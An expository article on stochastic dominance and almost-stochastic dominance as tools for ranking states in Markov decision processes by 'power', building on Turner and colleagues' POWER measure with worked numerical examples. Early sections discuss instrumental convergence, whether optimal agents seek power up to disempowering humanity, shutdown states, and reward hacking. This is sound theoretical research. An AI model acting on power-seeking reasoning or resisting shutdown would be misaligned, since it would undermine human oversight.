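# Stochastic dominance and its relaxations as models for comparing the power of states

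## Power as the ability to achieve many goals, and the example used throughout

Stochastic dominance is a method from economics and statistics for comparing uncertain prospects without assuming exactly how the person choosing feels about risk. One prospect dominates another if every decision-maker in some broad class would find it at least as good. In many pairs, neither prospect dominates the other, so economists have proposed relaxations of the test. One of these, almost-stochastic dominance, ranks more pairs by leaving the most extreme decision-makers out of the class.

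Comparing power raises a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent (a person, a robot, a piece of software) could end up in either of two situations, and we want to know which gives it more power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The answer is easy if one situation is better for every goal. Usually each is better for some goals, and then somebody has to decide which goals count and how much. Dominance rules are ways of making that kind of decision for risky prospects. To find out whether they also work for power, we first need precise definitions of "situation", "goal" and "able to achieve".

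### States, policies and value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty developed in operations research in the 1950s. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

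Nothing so far makes one path through the states better than another. A reward function $R$ does that. It assigns a number $R(s)$ to each state $s$, and the agent collects that number on every step it spends there. A *goal*, from here on, is just a reward function. Rewards may also count for less the later they come: the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. (So, a little confusingly, a high discount rate goes with a patient agent.) The optimal value of a state is the largest expected discounted total that any policy $\pi$ can secure from it:

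$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right].$$

### From optimal value to POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a measure of power from optimal value. They started from a philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent can achieve one goal, so its average over many goals seems like a reasonable measure of that ability.

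The raw average has two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it is already in, over which it has no control, and it tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Subtracting the first reward and rescaling the rest cures both. For a single goal, the result is the *attainable value* of the state:

$$A_R(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right).$$

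The weights on all rewards from the next step onward are $\gamma,\gamma^2,\gamma^3,\dots$, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the fraction in front turns a total into a weighted average. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, attainable value does too. POWER is then the average of attainable value over a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ on goals, the *reference distribution*:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[A_R(s,\gamma)\right]=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

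Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for a few cases in which each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. A state that the agent can never leave, such as being shut down, has POWER 1/2, the mean of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay put or move next door and stay there has POWER 2/3, the mean of the better of two draws. If the agent can visit the neighbouring state but must return immediately each time, POWER is $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, which falls from 2/3 for a very impatient agent ($\gamma$ near 0) to 7/12 for a perfectly patient one ($\gamma$ approaching 1). The neighbouring state adds less POWER in this case because the agent can spend at most half its time there.

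As $\gamma$ approaches 1, attainable value approaches the best long-run average reward, and the effect of any reward the agent collects on the way to its final destination shrinks to zero.

Attainable value assumes that the agent follows the best available policy, whether or not it could work out what that policy is. In Turner and colleagues' lottery example, some policy picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that you have the power to win. They offer a variant of POWER that uses only the best policy the agent knows about. The optimal version is simpler, and it is the one that matters for comparing states rather than agents' skill, but it can overstate the power of a real agent that can't work out the best policy.

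One could also count options instead of using values. An older measure, empowerment, is the maximum information that the agent's actions can provide about what it will observe $n$ steps later. In a deterministic world, this equals the logarithm of the number of distinct observations the agent can reach in $n$ steps. Turner and colleagues object that the result can depend on the choice of $n$, and give an example of a state whose empowerment alternates between odd and even $n$. They also give two states that have equal empowerment at every $n$, even though only one lets the agent choose an intermediate stop and a final stop independently. A measure based on attainable value avoids both problems but requires a list of goals.

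### The trouble with choosing a distribution

POWER depends heavily on which goals are listed and how they are weighted. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all its weight on the goal of being in the shutdown state, then the shutdown state has the highest POWER. So "this state is more powerful than that one" is shorthand for "more powerful on average, by these goals with these weights". The weights sometimes have a good rationale, for instance when a designer knows roughly which tasks a robot will get, but it is hard to see where they would come from for power in general. Even drawing goals uniformly makes a substantive assumption about how goals spread their rewards over outcomes.

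*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the problem using two kinds of agent. An easy-to-please agent finds most outcomes close to ideal and mainly wants power to avoid the few bad ones. A hard-to-please agent finds most outcomes close to worthless and wants power to reach the few good ones. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals doesn't know which kind it is. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power derived from first principles will either leave some pairs of situations unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

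Even people who agreed on the distribution could measure power differently, because averaging is only one way to combine many attainable values into a single number. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), for example, proposes an axiom that power increases when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, a shift that leaves an equally weighted average unchanged.

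One response is to stop requiring a single number and rank one state above another only when a whole class of goals, or of ways of weighing them, supports the ranking. This usually yields a *partial order*, a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. (Mathematicians also require that no two distinct items tie, but allowing ties is more convenient for states.) POWER never leaves a pair unranked, since it gives each state a number and any two numbers can be compared.

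Two states can be unranked without being tied. Suppose there are only two goals, and state A has attainable value 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second, while state B has 0.3 and 0.6. If a ranking must hold under both goals, A and B are unranked. They remain unranked if A's values rise slightly, to 0.85 and 0.25, because B still has the higher value under the second goal. Had they been tied, any improvement to A would have put it ahead.

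"Consistent" here mainly means *transitive*: if A is at least as powerful as B, and B is at least as powerful as C, then A is at least as powerful as C. Some plausible rules are not transitive. For example, three goals might rank three states, from most to least powerful, as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. A rule that follows the majority of goals then ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, so every state has another ranked above it. Any relaxation of dominance needs to be checked for transitivity, because the point of relaxing is to rank more pairs, and each extra pair could create a cycle like this.

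### Ability to achieve goals, and control over others

The definition of attainable value does not refer to other people, although in ordinary speech power often means power over them. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. In the sense of power used here, each friend has absolute power over the order. A reader commenting on Turner's post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* gives the example of a watch, which can give its owner more power by letting her keep to a train timetable, without controlling anybody. In a separate comment there, Turner describes the ability to achieve goals as broader than control over others and prior to it.

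Other definitions involve a second party. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), for instance, measures a person's power by the value she can guarantee no matter what messages an adviser sends her. This differs from the ability to achieve many goals, and a state could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

The distinction matters because people have used results about the first kind of power to argue for conclusions about the second. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this step. The argument he examines requires the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues' theorems concern agents that put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, whatever those are, and Thorstad points out that this is equally compatible with wanting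 to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. His point seems right, but the two kinds of power are related. As Tarsney notes, once agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's ability to get its way depends at least partly on the others' inability to stop it. Showing that the first kind of power leads to the second in a particular environment still takes a further argument, which a ranking of states by attainable value does not supply.

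In a May 2023 edit to *The More Power At Stake*, Turner wrote that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to want what their designers intend. When engineers train a system by reinforcement learning, reward is usually a signal for adjusting the network, and the finished system need not value it. His earlier essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is not best understood as a kind of utility function. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he maintains that reward functions don't represent goals, though he thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that some systems will pursue reward directly.

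This caution applies mostly to predictions of what trained systems will do. We can still use a reward function to score outcomes, and ask how well an agent could do from a given state under many different reward functions. The answer describes the state, and it doesn't depend on whether any agent internally represents those reward functions.

### The example

The example used to compare the rules has two states, S and T. It does not come from a published source, and its figures are calculated directly from the definitions above.

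From S, whatever the agent does, it reaches a junction with probability 0.9 and a dead end with probability 0.1. At the junction, it can choose any of three final outcomes, where it then stays forever. It can never leave the dead end, which is worth 0 for every goal. From T, the agent always goes to a fourth outcome and stays there. Under the reference distribution, the rewards of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. Only long-run reward counts ($\gamma$ approaches 1), so the rewards of S, T and the junction make no difference.

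Write $X_1,X_2,X_3$ for the rewards of the three outcomes beyond S, and $Y$ for the reward of the outcome beyond T. For any given goal,

$$A(S)=0.9\cdot\max(X_1,X_2,X_3)+0.1\cdot 0,\qquad A(T)=Y.$$

Attainable value is an expectation over what the environment might do. The risk of the dead end therefore reduces the attainable value of S by a tenth for every goal, rather than giving S the value 0 for one goal in ten. The only randomness left in $A(S)$ and $A(T)$ is the draw of the goal.

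The best of three independent uniform draws is at most $x$ only if all three are, which happens with probability $x^3$. Its density is $3x^2$ and its mean is

$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 3x^2\,dx=\frac{3}{4},$$

which continues the sequence of 1/2 for one draw and 2/3 for two. The mean attainable value of S is therefore $0.9\times 0.75=0.675$, and that of T is 0.5. By POWER, S is comfortably the more powerful state.

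The dead end's fixed reward of 0 is an assumption that differs from Turner and colleagues' uniform case, where a shutdown state gets a random reward like any other. If the dead end's reward were also uniformly random, the mean at S would be $0.675+0.1\times 0.5=0.725$. Fixing it at 0 means that no outcome is worse than the dead end under any goal, which is plausible for something like destruction but less so for a peaceful shutdown.

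S is better than T on average, but it can never yield more than 0.9, however good its three outcomes are. The outcome beyond T earns more than 0.9 for one goal in ten, and for all of those goals T is the better state to be in. T would also be better on average under a reference distribution in which nearly every outcome earned close to 1.

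## First- and second-order stochastic dominance

A state has a distribution of attainable values across the possible goals, much as a lottery has a distribution of winnings. Economists developed rules for comparing such distributions at the end of the 1960s, and the rules are easiest to understand when applied to money.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The outcomes here are numbers, and more is better. The *cumulative distribution* $F$ of a lottery $X$ gives, for every number $x$, the probability of an outcome no higher than $x$:

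$$F(x)=\Pr(X\le x).$$

If a lottery has cumulative distribution function $F$, its chance of exceeding a threshold $t$ is $1-F(t)$, so a good lottery has a *low* $F$.

A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery $X$, written $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. According to the expected utility hypothesis, people choose the lottery with the highest expected utility. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, calls this the predominant model of choice under uncertainty in economics, despite evidence that people may systematically depart from it.

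The shape of $u$ expresses an attitude to risk. If each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, $u$ is concave and its owner is risk-averse: she would take 5 for certain over an even chance of 2 or 8. If each extra unit adds more, $u$ is convex and its owner seeks risk. Unlike a goal, which scores states, a utility function takes amounts that are already numbers and says how much each is worth. "Judge" will be short for someone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some increasing utility function. ("Increasing" allows flat stretches throughout.)

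The small lotteries below do not come from a published source. Their figures follow directly from the definitions.

### First-order dominance

Compare an even chance of 2 or 8 with an even chance of 1 or 8. Nobody who prefers more to less has a reason to choose the second. First-order stochastic dominance generalises this easy case, and it has three equivalent definitions. Let $X$ have cumulative distribution $F$ and $Y$ have cumulative distribution $G$. Then $X$ dominates $Y$ by first order if any one of these holds:

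1. *Thresholds.* $X$ has at least as high a chance as $Y$ of exceeding every threshold, so $F(x)\le G(x)$ for all $x$.
2. *Utility functions.* $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]\ge\mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$ for every increasing $u$ for which the expectations exist.
3. *Coupling.* We can build two random numbers on the same random draw, one distributed like $X$ and the other like $Y$, so that the first is never below the second.

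Getting from thresholds to utility functions takes one integration by parts. Suppose that all outcomes lie between $a$ and $b$, with no probability at $a$ itself, and that $u$ is differentiable. Both cumulative distributions are 0 at $a$ and 1 at $b$, so the boundary terms vanish and

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)]-\mathbb{E}[u(Y)]=\int_a^b u(x)\,d(F-G)(x)=\int_a^b u'(x)\,\bigl(G(x)-F(x)\bigr)\,dx.$$

The slope $u'$ is never negative because $u$ is increasing, and $G-F$ is never negative if $X$ passes the threshold test, so the integral is at least 0. In the example, $G-F$ is 1/2 between 1 and 2 and zero everywhere else. For every judge, the first lottery's expected utility minus the second's is therefore exactly $\tfrac12\,(u(2)-u(1))$, which is at least 0.

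For the other direction, suppose that $X$ fails the threshold test at some $x^*$, so that $F(x^*)>G(x^*)$. MIT's microeconomics lecture notes, *Stochastic Dominance*, use a judge whose utility is 1 for any outcome above $x^*$ and 0 otherwise. Her expected utility is the chance of exceeding $x^*$, which is higher for $Y$, so she blocks the ranking of $X$ above $Y$. First-order dominance is so hard to satisfy because there is such a judge for every threshold.

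The coupling is also easy to construct when outcomes are single numbers. We draw a percentile at random and give each lottery its outcome at that percentile. If $X$ passes the threshold test, its outcome at every percentile is at least as high as that of $Y$. In the example, one coin is enough, with heads giving 8 in both lotteries and tails giving 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The utility form then follows without calculus, even for utility functions with jumps, because $u$ of $X$'s outcome is at least $u$ of $Y$'s outcome on every draw. The threshold form also follows, because whenever $Y$'s outcome exceeds $t$, $X$'s does too.

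First-order dominance compares distributions, so it does not guarantee the better result on a particular occasion. A coupling is a mathematical construction, and the actual lotteries need not share a coin. If two people toss separate coins for "2 or 8" and "1 or 8", one time in four the holder of the dominant lottery gets 2 while the other gets 8.

The coupling result is usually called Strassen's theorem. *Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019) calls the name formally misleading, since Strassen's paper mentions this case only briefly, as one possible application of a more general theorem, and does not state the dominance condition explicitly. For the general statement, which covers outcomes that we can only partly order, such as pairs of scores, Müller and Wiesel (2026) cite a 1977 paper by Kamae and co-authors in *Almost stochastic dominance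 via optimal transport*. *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) explains that the proof for partly ordered outcomes is non-trivial even when the set of outcomes is finite, whereas on the number line it is enough to match percentiles.

In the general case, nLab's *stochastic order* replaces thresholds with upper sets, which are sets that contain, along with any outcome, every outcome at least as good. Checking each score separately isn't enough. Suppose one lottery gives the scores (1,1) or (0,0) at even odds, and another gives (1,0) or (0,1) at even odds. Each score has the same distribution in both lotteries, but neither lottery dominates, because the first is more likely to give two 1s and the second is more likely to give at least one.

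### Second-order dominance

First-order dominance can't rank a guaranteed 5 against an even chance of 2 or 8, because the guaranteed 5 is more likely to exceed 4 and the gamble is more likely to exceed 6. But both have a mean of 5 and the gamble only adds risk, so a risk-averse judge should take the guaranteed 5.

$X$ dominates $Y$ by second order if $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]\ge\mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$ for every increasing concave $u$. The corresponding test uses the accumulated gap between the cumulative distributions,

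$$D(t)=\int_a^t \bigl(G(x)-F(x)\bigr)\,dx,$$

and requires $D(t)\ge 0$ for every $t$. $X$ may now do worse than $Y$ at some thresholds, provided it has already built up enough of an advantage at lower ones. The order matters: an advantage at high thresholds can't pay for a deficit lower down.

To prove that the two forms agree, integrate the earlier formula by parts once more, for a $u$ with two derivatives:

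$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)]-\mathbb{E}[u(Y)]=u'(b)\,D(b)-\int_a^b u''(x)\,D(x)\,dx.$$

The first term can't be negative if $D(b)\ge0$. The second has a minus sign, and $u''\le0$ for a concave function, so its contribution is at least 0 wherever $D\ge0$. The result also holds for concave functions with kinks, because smooth concave functions approximate them.

Conversely, for any $t$, a judge with utility $\min(x,t)$ values each unit up to $t$ equally and gives no value to units beyond it. Her utility is increasing and concave, and her expected utility for $X$ minus that for $Y$ is $D(t)$. If $D(t)$ is negative for some $t$, the judge with that $t$ prefers $Y$, so $X$ does not second-order dominate $Y$.

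For 5 against "2 or 8", $D$ is zero up to 2, rises steadily to 1.5 at 5, and falls back to zero at 8. It never goes below zero, so the sure 5 dominates.

*Relaxation of Stochastic Dominance Constraints via Optimal Mass Transport* (Dentcheva and Yi, 2025) gives two other ways to read the second-order test. The first uses the fact that $\int_a^t F(x)\,dx$ equals $\mathbb{E}[\max(t-X,0)]$, the average amount by which $X$ falls short of $t$. The dominant lottery's expected shortfall is therefore no larger than the other's for any target $t$. The second is that, for every fraction $p$, the average over the worst fraction $p$ of outcomes is at least as high in the dominant lottery. At $p=1$ this means that its mean can't be lower, and as $p$ shrinks to 0, its worst outcome can't be lower either.

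### Mean-preserving spreads

We get the gamble on 2 or 8 by taking the sure 5 and adding or subtracting 3 on a fair coin flip. This is the simplest case of a *mean-preserving spread*, a change that moves probability outward without changing the mean.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked when a random quantity $Y$ is more variable than another, $X$, with the same mean. They considered four plausible answers: $Y$ equals $X$ plus noise, every risk-averse person likes $Y$ less than $X$, $Y$ has more weight in its tails, or $Y$ has a higher variance. The first three are equivalent. "Noise" means a random addition $Z$ whose average is zero at each value of $X$, $\mathbb{E}[Z\mid X]=0$. "More weight in the tails" means that a possibly infinite sequence of mean-preserving spreads leads from the distribution of $X$ to that of $Y$. Rothschild and Stiglitz needed sequences because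 riskiness should be transitive, and two spreads in a row may not form a single spread.

Variance is not equivalent to the other three. A lottery that pays 0 with probability 1/5 and 6.25 with probability 4/5 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 6.25, while "2 or 8" has the same mean and a variance of 9. A judge with utility $\min(x,2)$ prefers "2 or 8", which gives her an expected utility of 2, against 1.6 for the other lottery. A judge with utility $\min(x,6.25)$ prefers the other lottery, which gives her 5, against 4.125 for "2 or 8". Both judges are risk-averse and they disagree, so the pair is unranked even though one lottery has a lower variance.

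Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, found an error in the original proof, in how one lemma constructs the spread. They modified the construction and showed that all the conclusions still hold. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) offered another repair. A spread under the standard definition changes the probabilities of four outcomes, while theirs changes only three, as the step from 5 to "2 or 8" does. Two spreads of either kind can produce any spread of the other kind, so the simpler definition is equally general.

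When the means differ, second-order dominance allows an unfavourable addition as well as pure noise. The dominated lottery then has the same distribution as $X+Z$, where $X$ is the dominant lottery and $\mathbb{E}[Z\mid X]\le0$. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (Guan, Huang and Wang, 2024) shows that a weaker condition is enough. The addition only has to average zero or less over the outcomes up to each point, so that $\mathbb{E}[Z\mid X\le x]\le0$ for every relevant $x$. For example, subtracting 1 from the 2 and adding 1 to the 8 turns "2 or 8" into "1 or 9". This addition breaks the classic condition because it is favourable when $X=8$. It meets the weaker one because it averages $-1$ over the worse half of cases and 0 over all of them, so "2 or 8" dominates "1 or 9".

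Hadar and Russell (1969), in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, and Hanoch and Levy (1969) brought first- and second-order dominance into the economics of choice under risk. Müller and Wiesel cite Hadar and Russell for the interpretation of first-order dominance as agreement among everyone who prefers more to less. Rothschild and Stiglitz acknowledge that both 1969 papers had recently given their own proofs of the link between concave utility and the integral test.

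### A pair that neither rule ranks

Now compare 5 for certain with an even chance of 4 or 10. The gamble has a mean of 7, and most people would probably take it. First-order dominance can't rank the two, because the sure 5 is certain to exceed 4.5 while the gamble has only a half chance of doing so, but only the gamble can exceed 6. Second-order dominance can't rank them either, because it requires the dominant option to have at least as high a mean and at least as high a worst outcome as the other. The gamble has the higher mean, but the sure 5 has the higher worst outcome.

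We can say exactly who stands in the way. A judge takes the gamble if $\tfrac12u(4)+\tfrac12u(10)\ge u(5)$, which rearranges to

$$u(10)-u(5)\;\ge\;u(5)-u(4).$$

Judges refuse the gamble if they value the single unit from 4 to 5 more than the five units from 5 to 10. One such judge has utility $\min(x,5)$, and gets 5 from the sure thing but only 4.5 from the gamble. Another has the smooth utility function $-1/x^3$, which gives $-0.0080$ for the sure thing and about $-0.0083$ for the gamble. A judge with logarithmic utility is also risk-averse but takes the gamble. Refusing can be reasonable. If a ticket home costs exactly 5 and you need it tonight, then 10 is not much better than 5, and 4 is a good deal worse.

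### The increasing convex order

Judges who seek risk have their own rule. $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ in the *increasing convex order* if $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]\ge\mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$ for every increasing convex $u$. The test mirrors the second-order one but accumulates from the top down. As Guéant (2026), in *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*, sets out, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X-t,0)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\max(Y-t,0)]\qquad\text{for every }t,$$

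so $X$ must have at least as high an expected excess over every threshold. Equivalently, the average over the best fraction of outcomes is at least as high, whatever the fraction. The proof is the same double integration by parts with the accumulated gap measured from $b$ downward, and the deciding judges now have utility $\max(x-t,0)$, so that only what they get above $t$ matters to them.

Actuaries call this rule the stop-loss order, because the expected excess of a loss over $t$ is the basic price of an insurance contract that covers everything above $t$. For them, a larger outcome is worse because it is a larger loss. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) lists "risk-seeking stochastic dominance" as the rule's name in risk theory, which fits better here because outcomes are gains.

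The increasing convex order does rank the difficult pair, placing "4 or 10" above the sure 5. A classical result, restated in *Separation Theorems for Increasing Convex and Weak 3-Convex Orders* (2026), explains why. Whenever this order ranks two lotteries, a first-order improvement followed by a mean-preserving spread turns the worse into the better. Here the first step raises the sure 5 to a sure 7, and the second turns 7 into "4 or 10". Risk-seekers like both steps. Risk-averse judges like the first and dislike the second, so they disagree about the pair, depending on which effect is larger for each of them.

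Even when all risk-averse and all risk-seeking judges agree on which of two lotteries is better, other judges may disagree. Consider a lottery that pays 2, 3 or 6 with equal probability and another that pays 1, 4 or 5 with equal probability. The running totals from the lowest payoff up are 2, 5, 11 for the first and 1, 5, 10 for the second, so the first dominates by second order. From the highest payoff down, they are 6, 9, 11 and 5, 9, 10, so the first is also better in the increasing convex order. But the first exceeds 3 with probability 1/3, and the second with probability 2/3. A judge who cares only about exceeding 3 has a utility function that is neither concave nor convex, and prefers the second lottery. The first therefore does not dominate by first order.

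| Pair | First order | Second order | Increasing convex order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2 or 8" and "1 or 8" | "2 or 8" | "2 or 8" | "2 or 8" |
| 5 and "2 or 8" | unranked | 5 | "2 or 8" |
| 5 and "4 or 10" | unranked | unranked | "4 or 10" |
| "2, 3 or 6" and "1, 4 or 5" | unranked | "2, 3 or 6" | "2, 3 or 6" |

### Rescaling the outcomes

First-order rankings don't change if we replace every outcome $x$ by $\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ is strictly increasing. $X$ exceeds $t$ exactly when $\varphi(X)$ exceeds $\varphi(t)$, so every threshold comparison on the old scale has a counterpart on the new one with the same probabilities. First-order dominance therefore depends only on the ranking of outcomes from worse to better, not on how far apart they are.

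Second-order dominance, unlike first-order, depends on the distances between outcomes. Squaring the outcomes turns a certain 5 against an even chance of 2 or 8 into a certain 25 against an even chance of 4 or 64. The sure thing no longer dominates, because the gamble now has a higher mean of 34. A different rescaling can create a ranking. Second-order dominance doesn't rank 5 for certain against an even chance of 4 or 10. If 4, 5 and 10 are relabelled 0, 6 and 10, which preserves their order, the choice becomes 6 for certain against an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble's mean is then only 5, and the sure thing dominates by second order.

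Second-order rankings do not change if we add a constant to all outcomes or multiply them by a positive constant, as Guan and colleagues note. An increasing concave rescaling, like the relabelling above, preserves existing rankings but may add new ones. The same is true of the increasing convex order under increasing convex rescalings. Anyone who uses either rule has to be able to justify the scale of the outcomes as well as their order, which will matter when the outcomes are attainable values.

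### Larger classes rank fewer pairs

The three rules differ only in which class of utility functions must give the same ranking. Adding functions to the class adds conditions, which can remove rankings but not create them. First-order dominance uses the largest of the three classes, so the other two rules preserve every ranking it gives. A class with a single function ranks any two distributions, since it only compares their expected utilities.

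Adding a judge to a group doesn't always change which lotteries the group ranks unanimously. If two judges both prefer $X$, for example, so does a third whose utility function is the average of theirs. But Rothschild and Stiglitz show that for any utility function that isn't concave, there is a pair of lotteries with equal means that all risk-averse judges rank one way and a judge with that function ranks the other way, so adding that judge to the risk-averse ones leaves the pair unranked.

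To rank more pairs, we have to remove judges. Moving from first- to second-order dominance removes everyone who isn't risk-averse. Even this drastic cut leaves 5 and "4 or 10" unranked, because judges with utilities such as $\min(x,5)$ remain. Almost-stochastic dominance instead removes judges whose utility functions are much steeper in some places than in others.

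## Almost-stochastic dominance

Suppose one lottery pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, while another pays one dollar for certain. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, pointed out that neither dominates the other by first or second order, because the gamble has a far higher mean but the sure dollar has the better worst outcome. For example, a decision maker with utility $\min(x,1)$ gains nothing from money beyond the first dollar. She values the gamble at 0.99 and the sure dollar at 1, and her preference for the sure dollar prevents the gamble from dominating.

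Leshno and Levy expected everybody in any real sample to take the gamble. They proposed leaving judges like this one out of the class, and called the resulting rules almost-stochastic dominance. The mean-variance rule, under which a higher mean and a lower variance are better, has the same difficulty. It can't rank a prospect with mean 1,000,000 and standard deviation 10.1 against one with mean 1 and standard deviation 10.

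### The violation ratio

Leshno and Levy measure how badly dominance fails by comparing areas. Let $X$ have cumulative distribution $F$ and $Y$ have $G$. Wherever $F$ lies above $G$, $Y$ has the better chance of exceeding that threshold, which counts against ranking $X$ first. Write $C$ (for "con") for the total area of those stretches and $P$ (for "pro") for the area where $G$ lies above $F$:

$$C=\int_a^b\max(F(x)-G(x),0)\,dx,\qquad P=\int_a^b\max(G(x)-F(x),0)\,dx,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{C}{C+P}.$$

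The number $\varepsilon$ is the *violation ratio*. Strict first-order dominance requires it to be 0. Under Leshno and Levy's rule, $X$ almost-dominates $Y$ if $\varepsilon$ is no larger than a tolerance $\bar\varepsilon$, which the user picks between 0 and 1/2.

In the million-dollar case, $F$ exceeds $G$ by 0.01 between 0 and 1, so $C=0.01$. From 1 up to 1,000,000, $G$ exceeds $F$ by 0.99, so $P=989{,}999.01$. The violation ratio is therefore about $1.01\times10^{-8}$, or roughly one in 100 million. For "4 or 10" against a sure 5, the pair that neither strict rule could rank, $F$ is higher by 1/2 between 4 and 5, and $G$ is higher by 1/2 between 5 and 10. This gives $C=0.5$, $P=2.5$ and $\varepsilon=1/6$. (Neither figure comes from a published source; both follow from the areas.)

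$C$ is also the smallest average improvement to $X$ that yields a lottery dominating $Y$. If the gamble paid 1 instead of 0 in its bad case, it would dominate the sure dollar outright, and the change would raise its average payoff by one cent, which is $C$. Leshno and Levy give an equivalent definition, in which $X$ almost-dominates $Y$ if some lottery close enough to $X$ dominates $Y$ strictly.

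Dividing $C$ by $P$ alone is sometimes more convenient. This gives the *compensation parameter* $\kappa=C/P=\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 1/5 for "4 or 10" against 5.

### Which judges agree

A tolerance on areas corresponds exactly to a limit on utility functions. Leshno and Levy's class for tolerance $\bar\varepsilon$ contains every increasing $u$ whose steepest slope is at most $1/\bar\varepsilon-1$ times its shallowest:

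$$u'(x)\;\le\;\left(\frac{1}{\bar\varepsilon}-1\right)\inf_{y}u'(y)\qquad\text{for all }x.$$

Only the utility function's slopes within the range of possible outcomes count. At a tolerance of 1/6, no unit of money may be worth more than five times as much as any other. Every tolerance excludes the judge with utility $\min(x,1)$, because her shallowest slope is 0.

Leshno and Levy's theorem is that $X$ almost-dominates $Y$ at tolerance $\bar\varepsilon$ if and only if every judge in this class finds $X$ at least as good. As in the proof for strict dominance, $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]-\mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$ is the integral of $u'(x)\bigl(G(x)-F(x)\bigr)$. Let $M$ be a judge's steepest slope and $m$ her shallowest. The stretches that count against $X$ can cost her at most $MC$, and the others must gain her at least $mP$. The difference in expected utility is therefore at least $mP-MC$, which can't be negative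 as long as

$$\frac{M}{m}\;\le\;\frac{P}{C}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1.$$

If $\varepsilon\le\bar\varepsilon$, everyone in the class meets this condition, so they all accept the ranking.

For the converse, suppose that $\varepsilon>\bar\varepsilon$. We can construct a judge in the class who objects by giving her utility function the steep slope $M$ where $F$ lies above $G$ and the shallow slope $m$ everywhere else, with $M/m=1/\bar\varepsilon-1$. Both bounds then hold with equality, so the difference is $mP-MC$, which is negative because $P/C=1/\varepsilon-1<M/m$. Her utility function has kinks, but the difference is also negative for a smooth function close enough to it.

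An objector who prefers 5 to "4 or 10" needs a utility slope more than five times as steep between 4 and 5 as between 5 and 10. The logarithmic judge, who takes the gamble, has slopes that fall from 1/4 to 1/10, a ratio of 2.5. The judge with utility $-1/x^3$, who refuses it, has a ratio of about 39. A judge with utility $-1/x$ has a ratio of 6.25, which is outside the class, but still takes the gamble. The theorem guarantees only that nobody inside the class objects. It also implies that first-order almost-dominance is a unanimity rule at any fixed tolerance, and so can't produce cycles.

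Before Leshno and Levy, Meyer (1977) narrowed the class of judges by setting upper and lower limits on their risk aversion, $-u''/u'$. Leshno and Levy grant that his restriction seems more intuitive but object that nothing indicates where the limits should lie, an objection that also applies to $\bar\varepsilon$.

### Between strict dominance and comparing means

As the tolerance falls towards 0, the permitted slope ratio grows without limit, so the class eventually includes every judge whose ratio is finite. Leshno and Levy show that $X$ strictly dominates $Y$ exactly when it almost-dominates $Y$ at every tolerance. This is because any violation gives a positive $\varepsilon$, and some tolerance is smaller than that $\varepsilon$.

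As the tolerance approaches 1/2, the permitted ratio approaches 1, leaving only judges with straight-line utilities, who compare lotteries by their means. The areas give the same result because $P-C$ is the integral of $G-F$, which equals $\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$. Therefore $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2 exactly when $X$ has the higher mean, so two lotteries can never almost-dominate each other.

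Guo, Wong and Zhu (2013), in *Almost Stochastic Dominance and Moments*, show that if we accept any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, first-order almost-dominance is equivalent to having a higher mean, however small the difference, which makes a large tolerance rather pointless. They advise choosing a value well below 1/2.

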